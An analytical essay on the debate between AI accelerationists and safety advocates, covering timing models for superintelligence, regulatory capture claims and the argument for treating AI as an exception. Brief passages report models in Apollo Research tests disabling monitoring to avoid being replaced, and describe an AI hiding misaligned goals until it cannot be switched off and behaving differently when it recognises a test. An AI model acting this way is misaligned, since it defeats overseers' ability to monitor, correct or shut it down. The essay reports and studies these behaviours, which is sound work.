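Bostrom made the case for counting future people in "Astronomical Waste", a short 2003 paper. Until its last few pages, accelerationists could easily mistake it for one of their own. He starts by estimating how many potential lives we lose by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10^13 stars. If settlers could support ten billion people around each one, each second of delay would lose about 10^14 potential human lives. The number is much larger if computers could run human minds.

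Bostrom concludes that reducing extinction risk matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. Suppose a settled universe would stay valuable for a billion years. A year's delay would lose a billionth of that value, while lowering extinction risk by one percentage point would save a hundredth of it. That reduction in risk is therefore worth a delay of ten million years, a figure Bostrom gave as a lower bound. On this view, people should still build powerful technology eventually, but surviving to build it matters far more than building it soon.

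The conclusion relies on total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the sum of well-being and that a happy life has the same value whether or not the person exists yet. Many people reject this view. Bostrom granted in the same paper that someone who cares only about people already alive has much stronger reasons to hurry, a position he came back to in 2026.

### How much risk is wealth worth?

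In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones leaves the distant future aside and asks how long a society should use a technology that makes it richer but might destroy it. He begins with a simple model in which everyone's consumption grows by 10% a year while AI runs, with a 1% annual chance of extinction. A planner can switch AI off permanently at any time, which ends both the growth and the risk.

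As people get richer, another dollar matters less to them and their lives are worth more to them in dollars. The planner should switch AI off when

v = g / δ

Here g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk, and v is the value of a year of life divided by a person's yearly consumption. Jones starts v at about 6, in line with standard estimates of what people will pay to avoid dying. With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, g/δ is 10, so AI should run until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

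How long the planner runs AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption adds the same amount to their welfare however rich they are. The planner then runs AI for 40 years, which raises consumption about 55-fold and carries about a one in three chance of human extinction. If γ is 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a 4% risk of extinction. If γ is 3, the planner stops in less than two and a half years. With any of these values, the planner never switches AI on if the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%.

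When γ is above 1, welfare has an upper limit. With γ at 2 and Jones's starting value, unlimited wealth would raise a person's welfare only from 6 units to 7, which would justify at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction. This weakens the part of the manifesto's case that rests on making goods as cheap as pencils.

Jones's results support accelerationists much more when AI improves health. If AI halves the death rate as well as raising incomes, his planner accepts a one-off extinction risk of roughly 25% to 30%, even with γ at 2 or 3. The planner is then weighing the years of life that AI could add against those that extinction would take away, so it no longer matters much that rich people benefit little from extra money. Andreessen's case for speed is therefore stronger when he talks about medicine than about abundance.

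Waiting gains the planner in Jones's model nothing, because the yearly risk never falls. Tom Houlden added safety progress to the model in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, a 2024 post for effective altruists. In August 2025 he reported that a coding error had produced wrong answers in his table of optimal pauses, and that the corrected version showed some worthwhile pauses the table had missed. The error is probably a reason to be cautious about these models' precise figures.

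Spending more on safety could also lower AI risk without making any patient wait, so accelerationists who worry about the harm from delay have a good reason to support it. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, compares AI with Covid-19. The United States in effect gave up about 4% of its yearly output in 2020 to deal with a mortality risk of around 0.3%, and many experts think the danger from AI is at least that large. He argues that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing it would be justified even if future generations are given no weight.

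### Could going faster be safer?

"Existential Risk and Growth" offers accelerationists a more surprising argument. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, wrote the first version in 2020, and the economist Philip Trammell joined him for a later version. They assume that the yearly risk of catastrophe depends on how advanced technology is and how much consumption society gives up for safety.

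Speed then helps in two ways. It shortens the time a civilisation spends at each dangerous stage. If a stage carries a 0.2% risk each year, the total risk is about 9.5% over fifty years and about 4.9% over twenty-five. Speed also makes people richer sooner, and rich people are more willing to pay for safety because they miss the money less and have a better future to protect. If society chooses its safety spending well, yearly risk first rises with technology and then falls, so faster growth can get civilisation through this "time of perils" sooner.

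The first effect applies when the danger comes from living with a technology, as the world lives with nuclear arsenals. Moving faster doesn't reduce the danger of a single step, such as switching on the first superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human), because the world has to take that step once at any speed. Hurrying may also leave less time to prepare. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that their result can fail if acceleration adds enough risk directly or if policy is bad enough. Many AI safety advocates think both conditions hold for AI, and the model can't show that they are wrong.

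In a 2021 model by Damon Binder, civilisation should keep delaying advanced AI as long as each year of safety work raises the chance of a safe transition by a larger proportion than the yearly risk of some other catastrophe. If that other risk is 0.1% a year, even quite slow safety research is worth waiting for.

### Bostrom's calculation for people alive today

More than twenty years after "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only the effects on people who are already alive. He doesn't claim that this is the right moral view, and he leaves the effects on future generations to later work. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient with a fatal illness. Without superintelligence, 170,000 people die every day. "One could equally maintain that if nobody builds it, everyone dies," he writes, reversing the title of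 a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With x as the chance of disaster, launching immediately increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

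which is true for any risk below about 97%. The figure depends on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence only raised life expectancy from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% compares launching now with never launching, though, and hardly anyone who wants a pause wants it to last forever. So Bostrom then lets safety research reduce the risk over time and works out the best launch date. These are his results for a case in which research cuts the remaining risk by 10% each year:

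| Assumptions | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All future years count equally | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Future years count 3% less per year | No delay | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Same, and life after AI is twice as good | No delay | No delay | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Same again, with aversion to risk | No delay | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

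Delays are longest when research lowers the risk slowly but is still worth waiting for. Very fast research soon makes the risk low, and if research achieves nothing, there may be no point in waiting.

Bostrom describes the overall pattern as robust, but parts of it depend heavily on how much future years count. When safety research makes no progress and all years count equally, the best choice at a 50% risk is to launch immediately. If each year instead counts 3% less than the one before, the best choice at the same risk is never to launch. That discount rate also lowers the 97% limit to about 44%.

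His death rate also overstates the harm of waiting. He turns a life expectancy of 40 years into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. But about 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is only about 0.76% of the population because most living people are decades from death. With a 20% initial risk and all years counting equally, using the real rate in his formula lengthens the best delay from eight months to about eleven years. That is slightly too long, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age. Even so, a correction like this turns a result that accelerationists might like into one that would satisfy many supporters of a pause.

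Bostrom also separates the time before anyone can build artificial general intelligence from the time between building it and releasing it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have the real system to study, so he favours moving quickly until then and pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some of his cases it's best to speed up development now to leave time for the pause at the end, which neither camp usually asks for.

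The best date to launch superintelligence differs between people. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should prefer an earlier launch, and giving their interests extra weight shortens the best delay. A cure for ageing that arrived without superintelligence would lengthen the best delay, since people would then have more time to wait.

Bostrom warns that the models don't support any particular policy, because nobody can simply pick a date. He lists many ways a pause could go wrong. It could come too early and discredit later pauses, push work into military projects or less cooperative countries, or become a permanent ban. Computing hardware could keep improving during the pause, so that AI would advance abruptly when it ended. He is least worried about a pause in which a leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, because that pause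 ends by itself when a competitor catches up.

### What Bostrom's critics say

Bostrom's paper disturbed people who had learned to worry about extinction from his earlier work. Commenting on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that ordinary people want things the calculation leaves out, such as happy lives for their children, a world that doesn't end, or a world they can understand. He expected readers to remember the surgery comparison and forget the qualifications. Bostrom conceded that this was plausible.

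Another commenter said that the same reasoning would have told every previous generation to gamble everything on a tiny chance of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago. That seems a little unfair, since a tiny chance of immortality would fail Bostrom's own test. The commenter's better point was that existing people care about the future, so a calculation for their benefit should take that into account. Bostrom answered that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to weighing them equally with all possible future people, and that one can study a single moral view without endorsing it. A third participant sided with him, citing falling birth rates and surveys in which people didn't find human extinction uniquely bad.

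In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom accuses Bostrom of leaving out consent entirely. Haggstrom wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, though he doesn't ask for unanimous agreement, which would amount to a ban. He thinks most people would find it absurd to be offered a thousand years of life in exchange for even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030.

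Bostrom's reply to Kulveit partly answers this by pointing out that a patient who makes the final decision about surgery can still want an analysis of the odds. But with AI, one patient's decision settles the matter for everyone, so Haggstrom's demand is hard to dismiss. The demand is also awkward for safety advocates, because nobody has asked the dying whether they agree to wait, and on Bostrom's figures many of them would have good reason to vote for an earlier launch than healthy people would choose.

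## Is AI caution a bid for control by a priestly class?

Haggstrom wants most of the world to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. Accelerationists predict that a few people who claim special insight into AI will instead decide who may build it, and some think safety advocates wanted this all along.

People who call AI caution a bid for control usually combine three accusations that need different evidence. They say that AI companies talk up the danger to get rules that keep out competitors, that belief in AI risk is a religion, and that nobody could enforce the precautions without a surveillance state. The third could be true even if safety advocates are completely honest, since the precautions they ask for could still lead to tyranny.

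### Baptists and bootleggers

The accusation about money is based on a model from the economist Bruce Yandle. In 1976 he joined a US government council where he reviewed proposed regulations. He assumed that regulators chose expensive rules because they didn't understand economics, and he was ready to teach them, but he found that many understood it well. He also found that companies didn't always oppose costly rules, and that some were afraid he might get rid of them.

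In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Yandle explained this by asking what each party stood to gain. Regulators want rules that are easy to enforce and don't annoy legislators. Companies and unions want protection from competition and new technology, which they can get from a rule that the public supports for some better reason. His example was the laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for them because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the legal sellers had to close. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle called the theory crude. By then, other scholars had applied it to subjects as different as antitrust and the North American trade agreement.

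Andreessen applied the "Baptists and bootleggers" theory to AI in his June 2023 essay, using Prohibition as his example. His Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI could destroy the world. His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if the government approved a few AI companies and shut out start-ups and open-source developers. He thinks the bootleggers usually win. After the 2008 financial crisis, he says, reformers wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail", but Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act and the same banks are now much larger. The banks did grow, but he doesn't show that the act caused their growth, and they spent years fighting parts of it.

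Yandle's Baptists get the bars closed, as they wanted, while Andreessen's are dupes who wonder afterwards where their reform went wrong. Neither version shows whether the Baptists are right about the danger. Yandle treats alcohol as a real public problem, and the bootleggers' profits don't show whether closing the bars reduced it. Andreessen concedes that bootleggers exploit Baptists even when the Baptists are right. If so, his argument is a reason to write AI rules carefully but has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

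Andreessen also stretches the word "bootlegger" to cover almost anyone who receives a salary or grant to worry about AI, including academics and think-tank staff. Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, followed one of its links and found Stanford researchers who had reported many benefits of AI along with some concerns.

Jacobs complained that Andreessen never asks about his own motives, although he gets richer if AI succeeds. Silicon Republic's *A16z's Marc Andreessen speaks out against AI doomer cults* (2023) pointed out that his firm had recently been investing in AI start-ups. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, Ben Thompson said that he rarely interviews venture capitalists because they tend to promote their own investments. Andreessen joked that Thompson's other guests were no doubt "pure as the driven snow", and he has a point, because nearly everyone in this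 argument is paid by somebody.

Many prominent safety advocates would gain nothing from a cartel. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, and PauseAI wants to stop the leading companies. But some funders of safety research have also invested in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who has paid for a good deal of safety research, led the company's first large investment round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook and the field's biggest philanthropic funder, invested too. Both may be sincere, but a rule that helped Anthropic could also have helped them financially.

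### Who asked for California's rules?

We can test Yandle's model by checking whether large companies lobby for proposed rules that would protect them, or at least don't fight those rules very hard.

The early evidence fit Andreessen's argument. Three weeks before Andreessen published his essay, Sam Altman asked a US Senate committee to create an agency that would license AI systems above a certain level of capability. Getting a licence costs a small company nearly as much as a large one, so established companies might like such a rule.

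A year later OpenAI opposed an actual bill, California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener had introduced in February 2024. The bill would have covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and protect whistleblowers. The state could have sued them over catastrophes, such as mass deaths or damage of at least $500 million.

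| Position on SB 1047 | Who took it |
|---|---|
| For | Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, the Center for AI Safety's political arm, more than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies |
| Lukewarm | Anthropic, which asked for changes and then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs |
| Against | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen's firm, the start-up investor Y Combinator, Andrew Ng, several Democratic members of Congress |

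Three of the companies with the most to gain from a cartel sided with Andreessen. Small developers were also largely exempt, because they don't spend $100 million on training a model. The start-ups' one serious objection was that Meta might stop publishing models they could build on if it became liable for how others used them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, saying that it regulated models by size when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

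A few of the bill's supporters fit the model better than the big companies did. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill, had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells safety testing, and developers who had to comply might have become its customers. After critics pointed this out, he gave up his stake and invited the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to give up theirs. Musk's motives are harder to judge, because he had warned about AI for a decade but also owned xAI, which was trying to catch up with OpenAI.

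### Sacks and Anthropic

The most prominent accusation of capture came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI. On 14 October 2025 he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He said Anthropic was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. He was responding to an essay in which the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had described AI as a mysterious creature.

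Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied at length. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reported that Amodei aligned himself with Vice President JD Vance's position on AI. Market Briefs quoted Amodei's promise of "speaking honestly about risks and benefits". Reid Hoffman, an early backer of Anthropic's rival OpenAI, also defended Anthropic.

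Amodei's best argument was that Anthropic had supported a law that places fewer demands on small companies. A month before Sacks's post, it had endorsed California's SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt from its heaviest duties. Amodei said that Anthropic had wanted that exemption, and that harming start-ups would make no sense because so many of them were its customers.

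SB 53 could still help Anthropic against large rivals. Economists call this raising rivals' costs, and it works when a rule requires what one company already does. Anthropic already published safety procedures, so SB 53 required little new from it, while a less careful competitor would have had to change its practices. But the law would have the same effect if Anthropic's motives were pure, because a company that believes in a precaution tends to take it first and then ask others to do the same. Its support for SB 53 therefore doesn't show whether it acted from greed or conviction.

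Sacks has since left that job and repeated the accusation. In August 2026 he said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers. Fortune (2026) answered that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is true, but a thriving industry can still be closed to new companies. Airliners are extremely safe, and two companies make nearly all the large ones. Licensing would fit the charge much better than SB 53's disclosure rules do, because a new company couldn't sell anything until an official approved it.

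Anthropic and OpenAI both supported two more Californian bills in 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405. Senator Jerry McNerney's first version of SB 813, from 2025, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI developers and given certified developers a defence against some injury lawsuits. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state and meet certain standards.

These bills come closer to Yandle's pattern than anything since Altman's testimony. Safety groups have long asked for independent checks, and SB 813 as McNerney first wrote it would give certified companies protection in court. A start-up that couldn't afford certification would have no such protection. Capture could also make the rules too weak. If developers choose and pay their certifiers, a strict certifier may lose business. Credit-rating agencies had a similar reason to be generous to the banks that paid them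 before 2008. Accelerationists rarely complain about this kind of capture, although people who fear AI should worry about it more than any other kind.

### Is the fear of AI a religion?

Andreessen argues that AI risk has become a millenarian cult by quoting Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism and inserting AI at each step. In his version, the coming transformation of society is the arrival of AI, the dramatic events that might change its course are bans and airstrikes on data centres, and the devout are the safety advocates.

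He has trouble only with the last step, where believers are rewarded in a purified world. He adds a qualification, that they will be rewarded "or at least acknowledged to have been correct all along". In the traditions that the Social Science Research Council compares with talk of an AI apocalypse, the story ends with the faithful enjoying a good and perfect world. Yudkowsky expects to die along with everyone else, so his forecast includes no such reward.

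The older hope for a Singularity fits the religious pattern much better. The writer Maciej Cegłowski gave the best-known version of this criticism in a 2016 talk, which Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) revisited. He called the belief in self-improving AI "Religion 2.0" because it promises immortality and a God that people build themselves, which accelerationists also hope for.

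Andreessen told Thompson that the movement started with the positive idea of a Singularity and that Bostrom and others turned it "entirely to the negative". He rejects both versions as "totalizing" and puts himself among people who expect slow, piecemeal improvement. Thompson objected that Andreessen's hopes for AI sounded far from modest. Andreessen's June essay had promised everything "from curing all diseases to achieving interstellar travel". The Economist's *The Singularity is Nigh!* counts 113 uses of "we believe" in his October manifesto.

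Whether safety advocates resemble a sect has little to do with whether they are right. Astronomers have good reason to track asteroids even though doomsday preachers have often predicted fire from the sky. The resemblance does matter when someone cites the group's agreement as a reason to trust it. People in a close-knit community influence each other's beliefs, so agreement among a hundred rationalists who fear AI is much weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred people who reached that conclusion separately. Hinton's and Bengio's views carry more weight because both had long careers in AI outside that community and came to share its fears late.

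Andreessen doesn't think their expertise should count for much either. He told Thompson that the nuclear physicists who campaigned against nuclear weapons and nuclear power were brilliant at physics and "catastrophically bad at predicting societal impact". This is a reasonable warning against letting AI scientists run the world. But part of the dispute is technical, such as whether training reliably gives a system the goals its developers intended. Hinton and Bengio are experts in machine learning, and Andreessen, who trained as an engineer, is not.

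Cegłowski's better objection was that AI risk is "completely inaccessible to experiment". That was nearly true in 2016. In 2024 Apollo Research, which tests AI systems, gave several leading models a goal and let them discover that their developers planned to monitor or replace them. Some tried to disable the monitoring. The tests were contrived and the models couldn't have escaped, but these were experiments that could have had a different result.

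### Thiel's Antichrist

Peter Thiel has a personal reason to feel betrayed, because he was an early funder of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. At the Oxford Union in early 2023, according to a transcript in New Savanna's *Peter Thiel’s second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023), he remembered the institute's early days as "accelerationist" and utopian. He said people there knew AI could be dangerous and thought they would have to work hard to make it friendly. When he met them again around 2015, they no longer seemed to be pushing for progress, and the group reminded him of "some kind of escapist Burning Man camp". He said it had moved from transhumanism to something Luddite.

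Thiel said that "Death with Dignity", a post Yudkowsky published in April 2022, confirmed his suspicion that the institute had turned against AI. In it, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity wasn't going to solve the alignment problem and should try to die with slightly more dignity. But by Thiel's own account, the institute had always believed that making AI friendly would take hard work. Yudkowsky came to think that nobody would do the work in time, and Thiel gave his Oxford audience no reason to think Yudkowsky was mistaken.

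Thiel expressed this disappointment in religious terms in four lectures in San Francisco in the autumn of 2025. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) gives the fullest account, based on recordings. He said the Antichrist would have been an evil scientist in earlier centuries, but in this one is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". Gizmodo quotes his next words as "It's someone like Greta or Eliezer", meaning the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky. In the second lecture he called Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist", though he didn't identify anyone as the Antichrist.

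Thiel argues that the Antichrist wins power by talking constantly about Armageddon and promising "peace and safety", a phrase from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians. In his account, frightened people accept a world government strong enough to keep the peace, and the Antichrist takes it over. Thiel thinks parts of this system already exist. SpaceDaily quotes his complaint that tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions have made it "quite difficult to hide one's money".

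Without the theology, this is a serious argument. Frightened people do give governments powers that they would otherwise refuse, and a world government would have no rivals to restrain it and no foreign country for dissidents to flee to. Thiel has long thought that people who worry about existential risk forget the risk of such a government, and he discussed that omission with the economist Tyler Cowen in Conversations with Tyler's *Political Theology* (2024). But Bostrom's 2002 paper lists a "repressive totalitarian global regime" among the existential risks, and describes an intolerant world government that mistaken religious or ethical beliefs might inspire.

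Thiel's description of the people he names is also wrong. Yudkowsky wants to stop one line of research, and Bostrom's 2026 paper recommends building superintelligence after a pause that might last only months. By casting them as servants of the Antichrist, Thiel "elevates a policy disagreement into a cosmic one", Fortune (2026) wrote. Thiel's own position is awkward, since he co-founded Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments. The columnist Ross Douthat has suggested to him that the Antichrist might find Palantir's surveillance technology useful.

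### What "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" argues

Critics who say that AI safety leads to a police state usually cite Bostrom's 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis". He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (good) or grey (mixed). Nobody has drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks we have been lucky rather than careful, and he asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make from some glass, a metal object and a battery. A few people in any large city would want to use one, and the police couldn't stop them all.

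Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall in global output of more than half lasting over a decade. In the default condition, states can't reliably prevent crimes that nearly everyone condemns, no authority can solve the hardest problems between states, and people's motives vary so much that somebody will always want to do harm.

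Black balls could cause devastation in several ways:

- **Easy nukes:** individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction.
- **Safe first strike:** powerful states can destroy their rivals and have good reason to do it before the rivals strike.
- **Worse global warming:** millions of people each have a reason to do a little damage, and the total is ruinous.
- **Surprising strangelets:** an experiment has a hidden danger that nobody intended.

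Bostrom thinks that stopping all technological development is neither realistic nor desirable, and he doubts that anyone could remove every dangerous motive. The general remedies left are extremely effective policing, mainly for the first case, and global governance, mainly for the next two. He sketches what the policing might involve in a "High-tech Panopticon", where everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Software scans the recordings, and "freedom officers" check anything suspicious.

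The Orwellian names are deliberate. Bostrom presents the hypothesis as an open question and warns that strong surveillance and global governance could themselves produce a permanent tyranny. But he thinks the possibility of a black ball is a reason to be able to introduce such measures, and he discusses building "turnkey totalitarianism" in advance, which he says would be dangerous even if nobody intended to turn the key. Accelerationists can reasonably find this alarming, because somebody might turn the key by mistake or out of ambition.

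The paper's argument is conditional, so one can reject its conclusion by arguing that black balls are rare or that defences can keep up with them. Thiel mostly argues instead that the remedy is worse than the danger. Whether he is right depends on how likely the harms from each are, and neither he nor Bostrom has good estimates.

### How much surveillance would AI rules need?

Andreessen thinks that stopping dangerous AI would require "a world government monitoring and controlling all computers". He also expects controls to spread, as he says they did on social media. He accepts that some speech should be illegal, but says that once companies had a system for removing the worst posts, officials and activists kept demanding that they remove more. He expects AI to become the "control layer for everything in the world", which would give enormous power to whoever decides what it may say. Jacobs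 replied that the people who fear extinction are mostly not the people who want speech codes, and that if we rejected every power that could be abused, we could have no laws at all.

Rules about training large models don't require monitoring every computer. To reach SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 calculations, a developer would need about 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for about three months, if each ran at 40% of its top speed. Someone with eight such chips in a garage would need about a thousand years. Very few buildings can house 30,000 H100s, and that many chips use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Andreessen told Thompson that advanced chips depend on a supply chain of highly specialised machines and that he would accept limits on China's access if they worked, although he doubted they would work for long.

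But the threshold won't stay out of reach. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. If that continued for six years, the garage would need about sixteen months, even with no better chips. Requiring today's largest developers to test their models can be quite unintrusive. But a rule meant to keep a dangerous ability out of everyone's hands forever would have to reach further every year, so Andreessen's objection to it is much stronger. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in their 2025 book that an international authority should monitor anyone with more than eight of the best chips of 2024, which would already include some garages.

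Leaving AI alone could concentrate power too. Fortune (2023) reported that Andreessen himself has said AI might lead to a world without work or to authoritarian rule. His essay describes the Chinese government's plan to use AI to control its population, and his answer is that American companies should win the race. This might prevent a Chinese dictatorship, but it does little about the winners' power. Vitalik Buterin, who shares many of the accelerationists' hopes, also worries about this centralisation.

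The investor Gavin Baker told Sacks's podcast in August 2026 that, according to people he trusted, Amodei had said Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Baker cited this second-hand remark as evidence that Anthropic wanted only itself and the government to decide who could use the most powerful AI. Even if Amodei did expect this, a company could reach that position by being far ahead of everyone else, with or without a licensing law. The plainest proposal for a priestly class came from the musician Grimes, who was the DJ at e/acc's rave. She suggested a "Council of Elrond", named after a scene in *The Lord of the Rings*, in which the heads of the main AI companies and "others who understand it" would set AI policy.

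## How do AI safety advocates defend making an exception for AI?

Techno-optimists would refuse to give a few officials power over almost any other invention, so people who want rules for AI have to explain why AI is different. Many AI safety advocates answer with the AI exception, the position that technology should generally go ahead quickly but that advanced AI calls for special caution.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, defend an exception for AI in close to its strongest form. On the book's website, they answer "No" to the question *Are you anti-technology?* They say they champion nuclear energy, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), the enhancement of human intelligence, and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. They think customers who understand the risk of a mad invention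 should be free to use it if it endangers only them. They also applaud London for burning coal to industrialise, although the smoke gave bystanders lung cancer.

Yudkowsky and Soares say AI differs from other technologies in "scope". They argue that gambling with your own life is less serious than gambling with the lives of your customers, and that it gets worse when you risk bystanders and then the whole species. In a longer answer, *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they call themselves "ardent fans of most technology" and reject the precautionary principle. They also think humanity should build superintelligence someday, once it knows far more about how to do so.

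The global scale of a possible disaster can't justify the exception by itself, because someone can imagine a tiny chance of global disaster from almost any invention. Yudkowsky and Soares add that AI will kill everyone "with high probability" on the current path. Someone who puts the risk at 2% can still defend an exception for AI, but has to weigh that risk against the benefits of developing AI faster, as Jones and Bostrom do.

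### Do people who fear AI like other technology?

Accelerationists may suspect that advocates who say "we love technology" before asking for a ban don't mean it. A survey could test this by asking people who fear an AI catastrophe about nuclear power, gene editing and economic growth, but no one seems to have published one.

The indirect evidence is mixed. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, writes that people around her had discussed AI risk for years. They were willing to try to design a godlike, perfectly good AI, but dismissed slowing AI down as hopeless or hostile to their friends in the labs. She noticed that people with a heartfelt appreciation of technology found it painful to be "superficially on the side of Luddism". That discomfort would be odd in people who opposed technological progress. *The EA-Progress Studies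 War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!*, by Collier and Crawford, compares effective altruism with progress studies, a movement to speed up progress. In it, Clara Collier says both treat technology as the fundamental factor shaping the human condition.

But Yudkowsky and Soares also warn that some of their pro-technology positions will be unpopular with their expected readers. Many people in the wider public who worry about AI probably dislike nuclear power and gene editing too. So the claim to favour nearly all technology is believable from Yudkowsky, who has made it in public for decades, and from much of the circle Grace describes, but nobody has shown that it is true of everyone who wants AI slowed.

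### Why trial and error might fail

Advocates of the exception start with an account of why technological optimism has usually been right:

1. Inventors seldom get a powerful technology right at once. Early steam boilers exploded and early aircraft crashed, and engineers learned from the wreckage.
2. To learn this way, people have to survive the failure, find the fault and fix it.
3. An AI more capable than its makers might stop them. If its goals differ from theirs, it could do better by hiding the difference until they can no longer switch it off.
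4. Tests on weaker systems may not reveal this, because a system that can't overpower anyone has no opportunity to show what it would do if it could.
5. Developers would therefore have to get the first such system right without having watched one fail. The history of technology is mostly a history of corrected mistakes, so it offers little reassurance about a mistake nobody can correct.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that rushing ahead and hoping for the best may be a great approach to the vast majority of technologies. They think it fails for AI because "we get no second chances". Their book compares the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't bring back for repairs. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one team's software used pounds of force where another's expected newtons. The mistake would have been easy to fix if anyone had caught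 it before the spacecraft reached Mars.

The weakest step is the fourth. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment research, objected in 2022 that Yudkowsky conflates the claim that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they can't learn anything useful before it. Christiano expects researchers to "learn a lot about alignment from experiments", as *Irretrievability or Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness Upon ASI* quotes him. The first Moon landing also supports his view, since it succeeded on the first attempt after four crewed Apollo flights had rehearsed nearly everything except the landing itself.

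Unlike a lunar module, an AI model might recognise a test and behave differently because of it. In his October 2025 speech, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Jack Clark of Anthropic said that signs of "situational awareness" had jumped in the company's latest model, which sometimes acted as though it were aware of being a tool. If a system can tell a test from real use, its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use.

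The two sides of the safety debate disagree about how much developers can learn from early systems. Someone who thinks the lessons will mostly carry over to later systems, and that abilities will grow gradually, can accept the first three steps and still expect ordinary engineering to be enough. The case for a long halt depends on the fourth step being largely true, but testing and disclosure rules help developers learn from early systems either way.

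### Optimists who are afraid

A week after Andreessen published his June 2023 essay, Patel replied with "Contra Marc Andreessen on AI", in which he agreed with much of what Andreessen had written. He thought that people exaggerate the harm AI will do through misinformation and inequality, that naive regulation would probably do more harm than good, and that it would be very bad if China overtook the United States. He also agreed that technology has enormously improved human life, and he expected abundance if researchers solved alignment.

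Andreessen had written that people build, own and control AI. Patel disputed the part about control, calling it "obviously false" that you will completely control any system you build. His examples, which readers quote on the Dwarkesh Podcast's website, included the Chernobyl reactor, whose builders didn't want a meltdown, and the virology institute in Wuhan, whose scientists didn't want to release a pandemic. Whether the institute released one is still in dispute. Chernobyl does show that people can lose control of a machine that doesn't want anything, but it also fits Andreessen's view of progress, because the world survived it and built safer reactors afterwards.

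Patel replied that if China developed advanced AI first, much of the harm would come from its probably neglecting alignment. One reader disagreed, arguing that the Chinese government would never tolerate a disobedient AI and so has a stronger reason than anyone to solve alignment. That is plausible, but an AI that reliably obeys a dictatorship would also be bad.

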